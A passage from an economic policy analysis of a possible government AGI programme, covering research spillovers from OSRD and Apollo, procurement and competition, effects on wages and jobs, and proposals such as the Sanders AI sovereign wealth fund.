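In the average case, private research was more than 11 times as large as public research, which gives $6. In the American aerospace industry in 2002 the two were nearly equal, and the same formula gives 64 cents.

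The study's headline result also covers only public money that companies spend on research. When the researchers added public funding for universities and state laboratories, they found no significant effect on business research. The study therefore provides evidence about contracts and grants to companies, but little about a project in a government laboratory.

Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, studied the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which organised American civilian research for the Second World War. Between 1940 and 1945 the OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. Its programmes produced radar, mass-produced penicillin and the early work on the atomic bomb. They compared patenting across "clusters", each consisting of one technology in one county, by the share of the cluster's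 wartime invention that the OSRD had paid for. Patenting trends were similar across clusters before the war, but by 1970 the clusters with the most OSRD funding were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than those with none.

Much of the growth came from new companies that started up or moved in and learned from one another. The wartime contractors and later government grants to the same places were not the main source. In the county around Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the main radar laboratory stood, electronics patenting in 1960 was ten times its pre-war level. Some of these gains may have come at the expense of other counties, since the study's figures on local jobs cannot separate new activity from activity that moved. But American patenting in the most heavily funded technologies grew over 50% more than patenting in Britain and France, so relocation within the United States cannot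 explain all of the gains.

The space race had much weaker effects, although more than 400,000 people worked for NASA or its contractors at the peak. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2023) tried to separate growth that NASA caused from growth that would have happened anyway because NASA chose promising places. They used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to list the skills a space programme needed, then searched American patents from before 1958 to see which industries in which counties already had them. They followed manufacturing in large urban counties from 1947 to 1992.

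The American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025) reports that space industries in the favoured counties grew by 35 to 50%. Neither other industries in those counties nor neighbouring counties gained measurably. Companies grew larger but not much more productive, even two decades after the moon landing. Each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, whereas ordinary government spending typically adds 60 to 80 cents, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor, one of the study's two economists, teaches. The study leaves out NASA's own research centres, universities and everything outside manufacturing, so it may miss some benefits, for example in software.

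Kantor attributes the difference to Apollo having combined and accelerated existing ideas while adding little fundamental knowledge. The OSRD paid for many new technologies with obvious civilian uses. The studies also measure different outcomes, and a county can produce more patents without its factories becoming more productive. Still, supporters of an AI moonshot most admire Apollo, which has the weakest record of helping other industries. Whalley advises judging such a mission by the value of its goal and not expecting a general boost to the economy.

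### What carries over to AI

Earlier programmes filled gaps that private investors had left. Before the Second World War, the US government funded almost no research outside agriculture, and Gross and Sampat warn that repeating the wartime policy might achieve less in today's larger and more global research system. The leading AI companies would seldom need public money to afford a project, so the argument that public funding helps those who cannot borrow applies mainly to universities and small firms.

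The defence study's percentages also cannot be applied directly to AI. If private AI spending is $230 billion a year and public spending is $5 billion, the study's formula implies that each extra public dollar would attract $24 of private money, an implausible amount. An AGI programme would also multiply public spending many times, whereas the study observed ordinary changes in defence budgets.

The OSRD's wartime programme was also small. In today's money, it spent less than twice what federal agencies have committed to the Genesis Mission, and less than a tenth of what an Apollo-sized AI project would spend in one year. It spread the money over dozens of research programmes and thousands of contracts. The best evidence that public research attracts private activity therefore favours a programme like Genesis over one very large training run.

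Secrecy would further reduce the benefits, because a project that guarded its model as closely as Aschenbrenner wants would give other companies little to learn from. Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, examined every significant postwar change in research funding at five federal agencies. In a 2025 revision, they estimate that civilian government research returned between 140 and 210%. In an earlier version, summarised by ITIF (2024), they found no significant effect of defence research on productivity, and they suggest this is because its results reach the public slowly. Moretti and colleagues estimate that the one-third increase in American defence research after the attacks of 11 September 2001 added only 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth.

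If the project published its methods, foreign companies would learn from them too. Moretti and colleagues found that public research in one country increases private research in the same industry abroad, particularly in countries with similar technology. This spillover is good for the world economy, but not for a government whose main aim is to stay ahead of China. Such a government would have to choose between publishing to attract private investment at home and keeping its methods from rivals.

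Shortages, however, are probably worse than they were in the 1960s. NASA's contractors could hire from a large manufacturing workforce, while an AGI programme would compete with AI companies for the same chips and the same few thousand specialists. Moretti and colleagues offer some reassurance. In their data, public money was associated with a larger rise in the number of research workers than in their pay, which suggests that more people move into research when funding grows. But researchers who move from other industries leave work there undone, and the study's more rigorous estimates were mostly too imprecise to show whether funding has this effect.

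### The government as the main customer

A buyer that accounts for most of an industry's sales can largely decide what the industry makes. NASA had that power in the 1960s, when private contractors employed about 90% of the people working on its programmes. Such a buyer can force prices down because suppliers have nowhere else to sell, but if it pushes prices too low, suppliers stop investing. If it is careless, they also learn to please officials and neglect other customers.

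The kind of contract also matters. Meigs (2025), in a report for the Manhattan Institute, compares NASA's own expensive rocket, the Space Launch System, with the launches NASA has bought at a fixed price from companies that own their rockets. Meigs estimates that the fixed-price contracts save the government billions of dollars a year. The companies can also sell launches on the same rockets to other customers, so government orders help to create a private market.

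A government could buy AI services this way, but AGI would be harder to buy. A fixed price requires a clear description of the product, such as a crew delivered safely to a space station, and there is no agreed test for AGI. The government would probably have to cover the developer's costs instead, which gives the developer little reason to limit spending. It could protect itself by paying at least two companies and comparing their progress, but it would then lose the advantage of pooling their chips.

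The US government is now one customer among many for AI. It would become the dominant one if it spent about as much as all other customers combined, or if it paid companies to keep their best models off the market. Even if it bought less, the government could change the industry by requiring models to work with competitors' software, which would let both it and other customers switch suppliers later.

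### Would support entrench today's leaders?

Kak and Myers West direct the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies. With the historian Susannah Glickman, they argue that governments which set out to build national champions often end up with complacent monopolies. Their main example is Intel. When Japanese chipmakers overtook American ones in the 1980s, the American industry asked the US government for help, and three successive administrations gave it subsidies, exemptions from competition law and favourable trade deals. In 1986 the Reagan administration threatened sanctions to secure a fifth of the Japanese market for American producers. In their account, lenient enforcement of competition law let Intel dominate the field, but it then invested too little in research and fell behind, and in 2025 the government had to take a 10% stake in it.

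The same could happen in AI without any formal monopoly. A multiyear contract lowers the winner's risk, so the winner can raise money more cheaply and outbid others for chips more easily. Glickman and colleagues also point to the Genesis Mission, through which the Energy Department will let companies use its genomic and other data to develop products. If only a few companies get such data, their rivals cannot buy an equivalent. There is some support for this worry from the Second World War. Senator Harley Kilgore complained then that OSRD money went to big business and a handful of universities, and that many contractors kept the patents. Gross and Sampat conclude that Kilgore was right to be concerned, because the clusters that received the money kept pulling ahead for decades.

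However, Intel's history does not prove that support caused its decline. Without help, American chipmakers might have lost to Japan altogether. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that later overtook Intel in manufacturing, began with a large investment from its government, so state money can create a challenger as well as protect an incumbent. It is safer to conclude that support does most harm when it comes without conditions. A government can open its contracts to new bidders every few years, give several companies the same data and require those it funds to publish some results. Glickman and colleagues object to "unconditional" support, so they could accept some programmes of this kind. Imposing conditions is politically difficult, however, because a company that officials regard as vital to national security can more easily refuse them.

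### What would disappear if the companies merged?

Competition limits what a company can charge, because dissatisfied customers can leave. A single national project would remove that limit. It might still charge less than companies do now, since a government has no need to make a profit and could use taxes to cover the cost of training the model, charging users only for running it. Officials would then control both prices and access, and a firm that the project refused to serve would have no other supplier. Quality would be the hardest to protect, because the project could not lose customers to a competitor and outsiders would have no similar model to compare it with.

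A merger would also end the trial and error that Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, values in competition. If four laboratories each try a different approach, and each has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%. A merged project that chose one approach would save the cost of the other three but have only a 50% chance of success. Thierer extends the argument to public shareholdings, because officials must choose which companies the state part-owns and may come to favour them over others. The officials may also be regulating those companies.

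A merged project could try all four approaches. The Manhattan Project developed several ways of making bomb material at once because nobody knew which would be fastest. But its teams had one source of money. If the managers of an AGI project closed a team too early, the researchers could not take their idea to another investor, as they can now. The calculation also assumes that today's companies try different approaches. If all four follow the same one, they succeed or fail together, and merging them loses little.

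Thierer's case is weaker against forms of state involvement that leave the companies separate. Grants of computing time may let a university test an approach that no company would fund, which would add to the process of discovery he values. Markets also do not always stay competitive on their own. Brookings' *Governing the AI Transition* notes that the 1996 Telecommunications Act required the Federal Communications Commission to open chokepoints, many of them controlled by established companies, and that the commission responded with more than 100 rulemakings and other actions. This example supports an active government more than a state AGI programme, because it involved regulation without public ownership, and Thierer himself prefers general rules and broad taxes to state control.

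### A public model as a competitor

Some researchers want the state to compete with the companies instead of buying from them or merging them. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) proposes "public AI", meaning models that public bodies fund, provide and govern, and that anyone can use. One version resembles a public option in banking, a basic service that private banks must at least match. If a private developer raised its prices or suddenly changed its terms, a hospital that relied on its model could switch to the public one. The possibility of switching could restrain the companies even if few people used the public model. Officials would also learn how AI works by building it, which would make them better regulators.

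The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *National Security Case for AI* (2024) goes further, proposing public ownership of some layers of the industry, such as cloud computing, data and models, along with rules for private companies like those for electricity suppliers. It argues that relying on a few unregulated national champions would endanger national security, and that the state should help protect the country by supplying some of the competition.

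A public model might not be good enough for people to use. Vincent and colleagues call this perhaps the biggest risk, and it has grown since they wrote. On Haydn Belfield's figures, each new generation of frontier models costs about ten times as much as the last, so a public developer that wanted to keep up would soon need a budget like that of the Apollo programme. It would then compete for chips and researchers with the companies it was supposed to discipline. A public service could spend less by adapting models that others have already released. Its models would be less capable than the best ones, but many users do not need the best, and the service would still limit what companies could charge them.

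Releasing a public model free of charge would not be enough to make it competitive. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines what it would take for AI to count as a digital public good, an openly licensed resource that meets an international standard. No AI system had yet done so. In the report's foreword, Tshilidzi Marwala, rector of the United Nations University, writes that an open model can remain out of reach for people who lack the data, computing power and skills to use it. A government that wants its model to compete must therefore pay to run it as well as to train it, and the running cost grows with every new user.

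A subsidised model could also hurt small firms more than the leading companies. The leading companies would keep the customers who need the most capable systems, while small firms selling cheaper models would face a rival that does not have to cover its costs. If those small firms closed, the leading companies would have fewer competitors. The government could reduce this risk by charging what the service costs to run, or by giving users vouchers to spend with any public or private provider.

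## Would workers gain or lose?

Private companies are already building AI that can do people's jobs, and they would continue without a state programme. A programme would therefore help or harm workers mainly by changing how fast machines take over tasks, which tasks they take over and who owns the machines. Economists break jobs into tasks to predict the effect of each change.

### What automation does to jobs

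Suppose an insurer employs 100 clerks, who spend 40% of their time copying data from claim forms. If software takes over the copying, 60 clerks can handle the same claims. Economists call this displacement. The saving may let the insurer cut its prices, and if it then sells a quarter more policies, it needs 75 clerks. The insurer may also find new work for people. If it hires 30 investigators to look into frauds it used to ignore, it ends up with 105 staff.

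More than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialities that did not exist in 1940, according to *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026). But pay depends on how many people can do the work. American air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, largely because controllers need years of training and guards need only a few days. AI that lets anyone do an expert's job can therefore cut the expert's pay even if it destroys no jobs.

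AGI could break the historical pattern, because a machine that can do most mental work could do most of the new tasks too. In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues argued that AGI is distant and that AI is too unreliable to replace experts in most fields, though it can already advise them. Their argument has since become weaker for work such as software, where the best models often finish tasks alone that would take a person a day.

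### Wages on the way to AGI

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) gives the most detailed account of what AGI might do to wages, using a mathematical model. The model divides work into tasks much smaller than those in a job description, such as recognising the expression on a student's face, and ranks them by how much computing power a machine needs to do them. As computers improve, machines can do more complex tasks. The model treats a new job as a new combination of old tasks. "Prompt engineering", for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing it down, reading the result and judging it, all of which people did before generative AI. New jobs therefore protect workers only if they include a task that machines still cannot do.

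If human work has a maximum complexity, perhaps because the brain's computing capacity is finite, machines will eventually be able to do all of it. If it has no maximum, or if society reserves some jobs, such as judge or priest, for people, there will always be work that only people do. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios.

| Scenario | Assumption about human tasks | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
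| Business as usual | No maximum complexity; machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Machines can do every task within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do every task within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but some very hard ones remain | Collapse early, then begin to recover around year 9 |

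After wages collapse, a worker earns no more than a machine doing the same work. Output in the two AGI scenarios eventually grows by 18% a year while wages stagnate. The model's one typical household owns all the capital, so its total income still rises. Real households own very different amounts of capital, and those with little would need dividends or other transfers to share in the growth.

Wages can collapse well before machines can do everything. Producing most things requires many different tasks, so people who do the tasks that machines cannot do are valuable as long as they are scarce. Each time machines take over another task, the people who did it must compete for the tasks that remain. In the model, labour stops being scarce when the share of tasks that machines can do exceeds

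*K* / (*K* + *L*)

where *L* is the number of workers and *K* is the capacity of the existing machines, measured in workers. If the two are equal, the threshold is half of all tasks. If machines have ten times the capacity of the workforce, it is 91%. In one such example, wages rise until machines can do about 83% of tasks and then fall by about 85%. Building more machines raises the threshold and so supports wages, whereas finding more tasks for machines to do eventually lowers them.

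In the long run, wages depend on which of these happens faster. Suppose that machines take over a fraction *a* of the remaining human tasks each year, and that the stock of capital can grow at a long-run rate *G*. Let *σ* measure how easily one task can substitute for another, with 0 meaning not at all. When some tasks always remain, the growth rate of wages is:

- *a* / (1 − *σ*), if *a* is at most (1 − *σ*)*G*
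- (*G* − *a*) / *σ*, if *a* is between (1 − *σ*)*G* and *G*
- zero, after a collapse, if *a* is greater than *G*

Korinek and Suh's simulations set *σ* at 0.5, and their other assumptions make *G* equal to 18%. These values give the following results.

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Long-run wage growth |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2% |
| 5% | 10% |
| 9% | 18% |
| 12% | 12% |
| 15% | 6% |
| 18% | 0% |
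| Over 18% | 0%, after wages collapse |

Faster automation can therefore be good or bad for workers. A programme that raised the pace of automation from 1% to 5% would make wages grow five times as fast, while one that raised it from 9% to 15% would cut wage growth by two-thirds. The 18% in the table comes from illustrative assumptions about saving and productivity, so the real pace at which wages would collapse could be different. If capital could grow by only 6% a year, wages would grow fastest when machines took over 3% of the remaining tasks a year, and would collapse if machines took over more than 6%.

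The results also depend on other assumptions. If production also needs land or minerals, whose supply cannot grow, wages eventually collapse even under business as usual. But if AI speeds up research, better technology can make wages rise again after a collapse. When Korinek and Suh allow workers to differ in skill, a shrinking group with the skills that are hardest to automate earns more and more while everyone else's pay falls.

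### The labour market in late 2026

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a quarter of American workplaces now use AI. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. This count misses jobs that companies leave unfilled, and may include cuts they would have made anyway. Monthly figures also vary widely. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas recorded 38,579 cuts attributed to AI in May 2026 but only 1,265 in October.

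Goldman Sachs has also estimated AI's effect on jobs without relying on company announcements. As of June, its model showed AI reducing employment in the affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. In another analysis, Goldman estimated that AI had slowed American job growth by about 16,000 jobs a month over a year and raised unemployment by 0.1 percentage points. That analysis did not fully count the people hired to build data centres.

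Goldman estimates that construction employment linked to data centres has risen 319,000 above its normal trend since 2022. Subtracting the layoffs from this number would not give AI's net effect on jobs, because the layoff figure counts announcements while the construction figure is an estimated departure from a trend. The construction jobs are the easiest to attribute to AI, but they come from investment in AI rather than its use, and they end when the buildings are finished.

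The best evidence that AI itself reduces employment comes from data on young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no economy-wide loss of jobs. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

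Higher interest rates are a rival explanation, because many jobs exposed to AI are in industries such as finance that suffer when borrowing becomes expensive. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites research by Iscenko and Millet showing that job advertisements in exposed occupations began to fall before ChatGPT's release, around the time rates rose. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) replies that the gap persists after allowing for interest rates and remote work, and that it also appears outside the technology industry.

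In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) found a similar gap in government data, but also found one after earlier recessions. Young workers' employment in exposed industries recently fell by about 16% relative to the comparison groups, compared with 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008–09 recession. Older workers in the same industries also lost jobs in those recessions, but apparently have not this time. This pattern is consistent with AI replacing beginners, but does not prove that it is. AI probably explains part of the gap, but the data do not show how much.

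Studies that find AI has no effect on total employment do not necessarily rule out large job losses. In *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, Meng and Chen (2026) note that American workers report saving between 1.4 and 2.2% of their hours by using AI. If employers had turned all that time into job cuts, the loss would be equivalent to roughly 2 to 3.5 million of the country's about 160 million jobs. Meng and Chen reanalysed two studies that had found no clear effect, and neither was precise enough to rule out a loss that large.

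Other bad news for workers is harder to blame on AI. American payrolls shrank by 6,000 in November 2026, but employers planning job cuts this year have cited economic conditions more often than AI. Labour's share of national income has fallen substantially over the past 45 years, according to Acemoglu and colleagues. INET's *Steering AI to Enhance Jobs and Prepare for Future Transformation* reports that output per person has roughly doubled since 1980, while the median American wage has grown by barely 10% after inflation. Older kinds of automation may have contributed to both trends, but most of the change came before generative AI.

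These figures do not show which of Korinek and Suh's scenarios is right. Wages rise at first even in the baseline AGI scenario, so a fairly calm labour market in 2026 is no evidence against a later collapse.

### What a state programme could change

Korinek and Suh do not model a public AGI programme, but their results suggest that one might affect wages by bringing AGI forward. If AGI is going to make wages collapse, they would collapse sooner, leaving less time to build up capital or give people another source of income. If many tasks will still be left for people, faster automation could instead raise wages sooner.

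A programme led by security officials might speed up the invention of AGI more than its use. In one version of the model, some capital, such as AI chips, can do only one kind of task, and people keep doing work that machines could do until there are enough chips. A government that took chips from companies to train one huge AI system would leave fewer for running the systems that replace workers, so it could delay automation before speeding it up. Wages would fall as more chips became available, and would start to recover only after machines were doing all the tasks that had become automatable.

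A government that controlled the only AGI could also limit how quickly employers got to use it. Korinek and Suh simulate this policy in the baseline AGI scenario, with a planner who wants wages to grow as fast as possible. The planner lets automation run freely for 14 years and then slows it down. Wages keep growing instead of collapsing. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually it forgoes almost everything it could have produced.

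Security officials would restrict release for a different reason, to keep the model's hacking or weapons skills from enemies. They might still release a version that does only office work, which could displace far more people. They would also have to stop companies from selling similar models, which would require a centralised project or a ban. If Chessen and Martell are right that the advantage goes to the country that applies AI most widely, a government competing with China would have a strong reason not to hold the model back.

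Some economists would rather change what AI does than how fast it spreads. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance. One gives instructions so detailed that untrained people can follow them, which makes a mechanic's training almost worthless. Another helps trained mechanics diagnose difficult faults, and a third teaches them to repair spacecraft. An airline may prefer the first even if it is less productive, because workers who are easy to replace cannot demand a large share of the profits. Developers would then build that kind of tool because their customers want to buy it.

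The government has considerable power to steer AI towards the other two kinds of tool. It pays for 43% of American health care and 92% of school education, so it could buy AI that helps nurses and teachers do more. After a 2009 law rewarded hospitals for adopting electronic records, the share using them rose from about 10% to nearly 100% in less than a decade. INET also suggests requiring applicants for public research grants to assess how their work would affect jobs. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) finds that steering is most valuable where the social safety net is weak, but that redistributing income does more good once technology has reduced the value of labour far enough.

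An AGI programme would probably draw effort away from tools that help workers. Acemoglu and colleagues blame the pursuit of AGI for this effect, since it aims to build machines that can do what workers do. Security officials would have little reason to change that aim, and would judge a model by its capabilities rather than its effect on jobs. The economist Joshua Gans has a more basic objection, that nobody has clearly defined "pro-worker AI". If experts cannot agree on which tools qualify, officials would struggle to require them in a contract.

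The government could also automate its own offices first. It would not need to persuade private employers, and it could correct mistakes before others copied them. The US Patent and Trademark Office began adding AI to its search software in 2021, and by June 2024 almost 80% of its examiners had used it. Searches that once took hours now take seconds. Examiners gain if the office uses the extra time for more thorough examinations, but some could lose their jobs if it uses the tool only to do the same work faster. Acemoglu and colleagues only tentatively call the tool pro-worker.

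The patent office developed the tool with a contractor, Accenture Federal Services, and did not need an AGI programme to do so. A security-led programme would probably serve soldiers and intelligence analysts before patent examiners. Automating the civil service might also do political harm, because a government that needs fewer officials, or less tax from workers, depends on the cooperation of fewer people.

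A programme would certainly create some construction jobs. Annual American investment in AI hardware has risen by $697 billion since 2022, or $1 billion for about every 460 of Goldman's extra construction jobs. At that rate, an Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year would support about 110,000 jobs, less than 0.1% of American employment. If electricians were scarce, many of these workers would come from private building sites. Few of the jobs would last. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the American Edge Project that the data-centre boom will create 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only about 697,000 permanent ones.

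A secret AGI project would also employ few researchers. Aschenbrenner expects a few hundred, and most of them would already have jobs in AI. More of the money from grants to scientists, like those of the Genesis Mission, goes to people and less to chips. But if Genesis doubles scientists' productivity, laboratories could hire more of them or do the same research with half as many.

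## Who would receive the returns?

If AGI makes wages collapse, people who own little capital will need another source of income. Funding AI research through their taxes does not give them one, because a company that turns publicly funded research into a product normally keeps the profit. Taxpayers then pay full price for a product they helped to fund.

### How a government can get a return

Suppose a grant helps a company build a model with sales of $10 billion a year. The company makes a profit of $2 billion in a good year and loses $2 billion in a bad year. The table shows what the public would receive under each of four methods.

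| Method | Good year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Profits tax at the US federal rate of 21% | $420 million | Nothing |
| Royalty of 2% of sales | $200 million | $200 million |
| 5% of the shares, if the company pays out half its after-tax profit | $40 million | Nothing |
| Free or cheap access | Whatever users would otherwise have paid | The same, unless the company fails |

The profits tax brings in ten times as much as the shares, and the government collects it whether or not it paid for the research. But the table leaves out two advantages of shares. They can become valuable years before the company owes any profits tax, because their price depends on the profits investors expect, and they can carry votes. A royalty brings in money even when the company is making a loss, though the company may pass the cost on to customers. Cheap access helps only the people who use the service.

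A public wealth fund holds shares or money from the government and pays the returns to citizens or into the budget. A government can also buy shares in young companies before they become expensive. In 2026, Britain launched a £500 million fund to support domestic AI start-ups, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026). In a centralised project, the state would own the model outright, so it would receive all the profits and bear all the losses.

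### The Sanders bill

The most ambitious American proposal would take shares from AI companies whether or not they had received public money. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. Sanders had made the moral case for it in a New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. AI models learned from books, songs, computer code and conversations that millions of people produced, mostly without permission or payment, so in his view the public should own part of the result. That is an argument for some payment, but it does not explain why the right share is half. Nor does it explain why only Americans should receive it, since people all over the world wrote the training data. (The philosopher Nick Bostrom's "open global investment" model would instead let people in any country buy shares.)

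The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI. The company would pay by issuing new shares to the Treasury until the Treasury held half. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million, which would halve every existing owner's stake. A company that paid too little would owe 60% instead of 50%. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the Treasury the same number, although Sanders calls this a one-time tax.

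The bill covers data centres, AI chips, advanced robots and models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, so it would apply to Nvidia as well as to OpenAI. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimates the fund's value at current share prices. If half of the industry is worth $7 trillion, the whole is worth $14 trillion. OpenAI, which investors valued at $852 billion, would account for about 6% of that, so most of the fund's wealth would come from chipmakers and large technology companies.

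Many of those companies also have other businesses, and the bill would give them 90 days to separate them from AI. Google, for example, would have to split its models and data centres from its search engine, which depends on both. The telephone company AT&T took about two years to break itself up after agreeing to do so in 1982.

Seven commissioners would manage the fund and cast its votes. The president would nominate them from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House, and the Senate would confirm them. One seat would go to a representative of labour, and others to people with experience of public investment, AI, privacy, and public safety or national security. The commission would appoint as many directors to each company's board as the fund's shares allowed. These directors could put worker welfare, public safety, fair competition or the environment ahead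 of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for it. With half the votes, the commission could block a decision but could not impose one if every other shareholder objected. In publicly listed companies, however, many small shareholders do not vote, so the commission would usually win.

### OpenAI's offer and the alternatives

According to Ma's *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, first suggested a public stake to President Trump in early 2025. In April 2026 OpenAI published a plan for a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI executives had suggested that the leading American AI companies each give 5% of their shares to a fund like Alaska's, which invests oil money and pays residents a yearly dividend (Reuters,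 on CTV News). Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would take part, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*.

Trump likes the idea of voluntary stakes. "It would be a beautiful thing," he told reporters in June (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). The White House has not said how large a stake it wants, and his advisers reportedly disagree about where the shares should go. According to Munis (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supports a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would rather use the shares for investment accounts for children called Trump Accounts.

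As alternatives, Anthropic has suggested national wealth funds with stakes in AI, a "digital dividend" paid to Americans out of taxes on the AI sector, and capital accounts for people, starting with those whose jobs are most exposed to AI. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also written that taxes on AI companies or on capital gains could finance a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. Taxes would spread the gains without making the government a part-owner of the companies it regulates.

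By early December 2026 the Sanders bill had not become law, and neither the White House nor OpenAI had announced a deal. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call thought it unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. The talks with OpenAI were "very preliminary" in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. The Congressional Research Service noted in late August that the White House had published no details as of July.

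Even a voluntary deal would probably need Congress to pass a law. The administration had a law to rely on when it took its Intel stake, but no equivalent law covers AI developers. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* reports a point made by Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute, that an executive order cannot create one. Congress would have to set up the fund, choose an agency to hold the shares and decide what to do with the income. Companies or their shareholders could also challenge the Sanders bill in court. The American constitution gives Congress wide powers to tax but requires it to compensate owners when it takes their property, and judges would have to decide whether a 50% levy in shares is a tax or a taking of property.

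### What each person would receive

A $7 trillion fund that paid out 5% a year would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,020 for each of some 342 million Americans. A 5% stake in OpenAI would be worth $42.6 billion and, at the same payout rate, would provide $2.1 billion a year, or about $6 per person. If every company that the Sanders bill covers gave a 5% stake, the payment would be about $100 per person a year. These sums would shrink if share prices fell.

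| Fall in valuations | Sanders fund | Payment per person | OpenAI stake | Payment per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 trillion | $1,020 | $42.6 billion | $6.20 |
| 25% | $5.25 trillion | $770 | $32 billion | $4.70 |
| 50% | $3.5 trillion | $510 | $21.3 billion | $3.10 |
| 80% | $1.4 trillion | $205 | $8.5 billion | $1.25 |

An 80% fall is extreme, but the technology-heavy Nasdaq index lost nearly that much between 2000 and 2002. The bill could itself push prices down, because investors would pay less for a company whose directors might put other goals before profit.

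Even at full valuations, the companies would struggle to pay for a $1,000 dividend. The bill prohibits payouts that would require the fund to sell shares. Sanders told reporters the money would come from company dividends, though he acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable. A company must normally pay private shareholders the same dividend per share as the fund, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for the fund to receive $350 billion. That is more than all AI-related investment in the United States in 2026, which the Congressional Research Service puts at close to $600 billion. If the companies instead paid out 1% of their value, roughly the average for large American companies, each person would receive about $200 a year.

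Congress would also have to approve the spending, and the bill allows it to use the money for health care, education, housing and the environment as well as direct payments. Sanders's $1,000 figure is based on all of the money going to direct payments.

### Lessons from Intel, Norway and Alaska

The US government's stake in Intel shows that a government can earn more from shares than from a grant. The Trump administration bought the 10% stake in August 2025 with money from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidised American chip factories. The Biden administration had promised Intel a grant without asking for shares. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the stake was worth about five times what the government had paid. Other chip shares also rose, but Intel's rose much more.

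Some of the government's gain on its Intel shares may have come from favouritism. Sebastian Mallaby, who co-hosts the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, recalls a New York Times report that Lutnick called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and asked them to consider Intel when they needed chips. Any orders Intel won this way might otherwise have gone to its competitors. Mallaby also doubts that the government will sell its shares, and if it keeps them, taxpayers may never receive the gain. He thinks Intel has cut about 15% of its workforce since the deal, so public ownership did not protect jobs, even though creating jobs was one aim of the CHIPS Act.

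The US government has managed stakes in companies more carefully before. After the 2008 financial crisis, it owned about 60% of General Motors and 92% of the insurer AIG. Congress had approved the rescues, which aimed to keep the companies from failing, and the government had sold its shares by about 2013. The current administration has announced 30 investments worth $26.7 billion through four agencies, with no single law to govern them and no plan for when to sell.

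Norway set up its sovereign wealth fund in 1990 to invest its oil revenue. The fund now holds well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, according to Zuckerman's *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*. It owns small stakes in thousands of companies, so a crash in one industry would cost it only part of its value. It also invests only abroad, so the Norwegian government seldom regulates the companies it partly owns. An American AI fund would have neither protection. Norway's budget rule limits spending from the fund to about 3% of its value in a normal year, and the money pays for public services. At that rate, the Sanders fund would provide about $610 per person a year.

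Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from a permanent fund. Voters approved the fund in 1976 to hold part of the state's oil revenue, and it is now worth over $89 billion, according to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. It fell by more than two-thirds over this period without a comparable fall in the fund's value. State politicians set the dividend, and they also use the fund's earnings to pay for public services. The 2025 dividend cost less than 1% of the fund's value. With a national AI fund, Congress would also have to choose each year between paying citizens and funding other spending.

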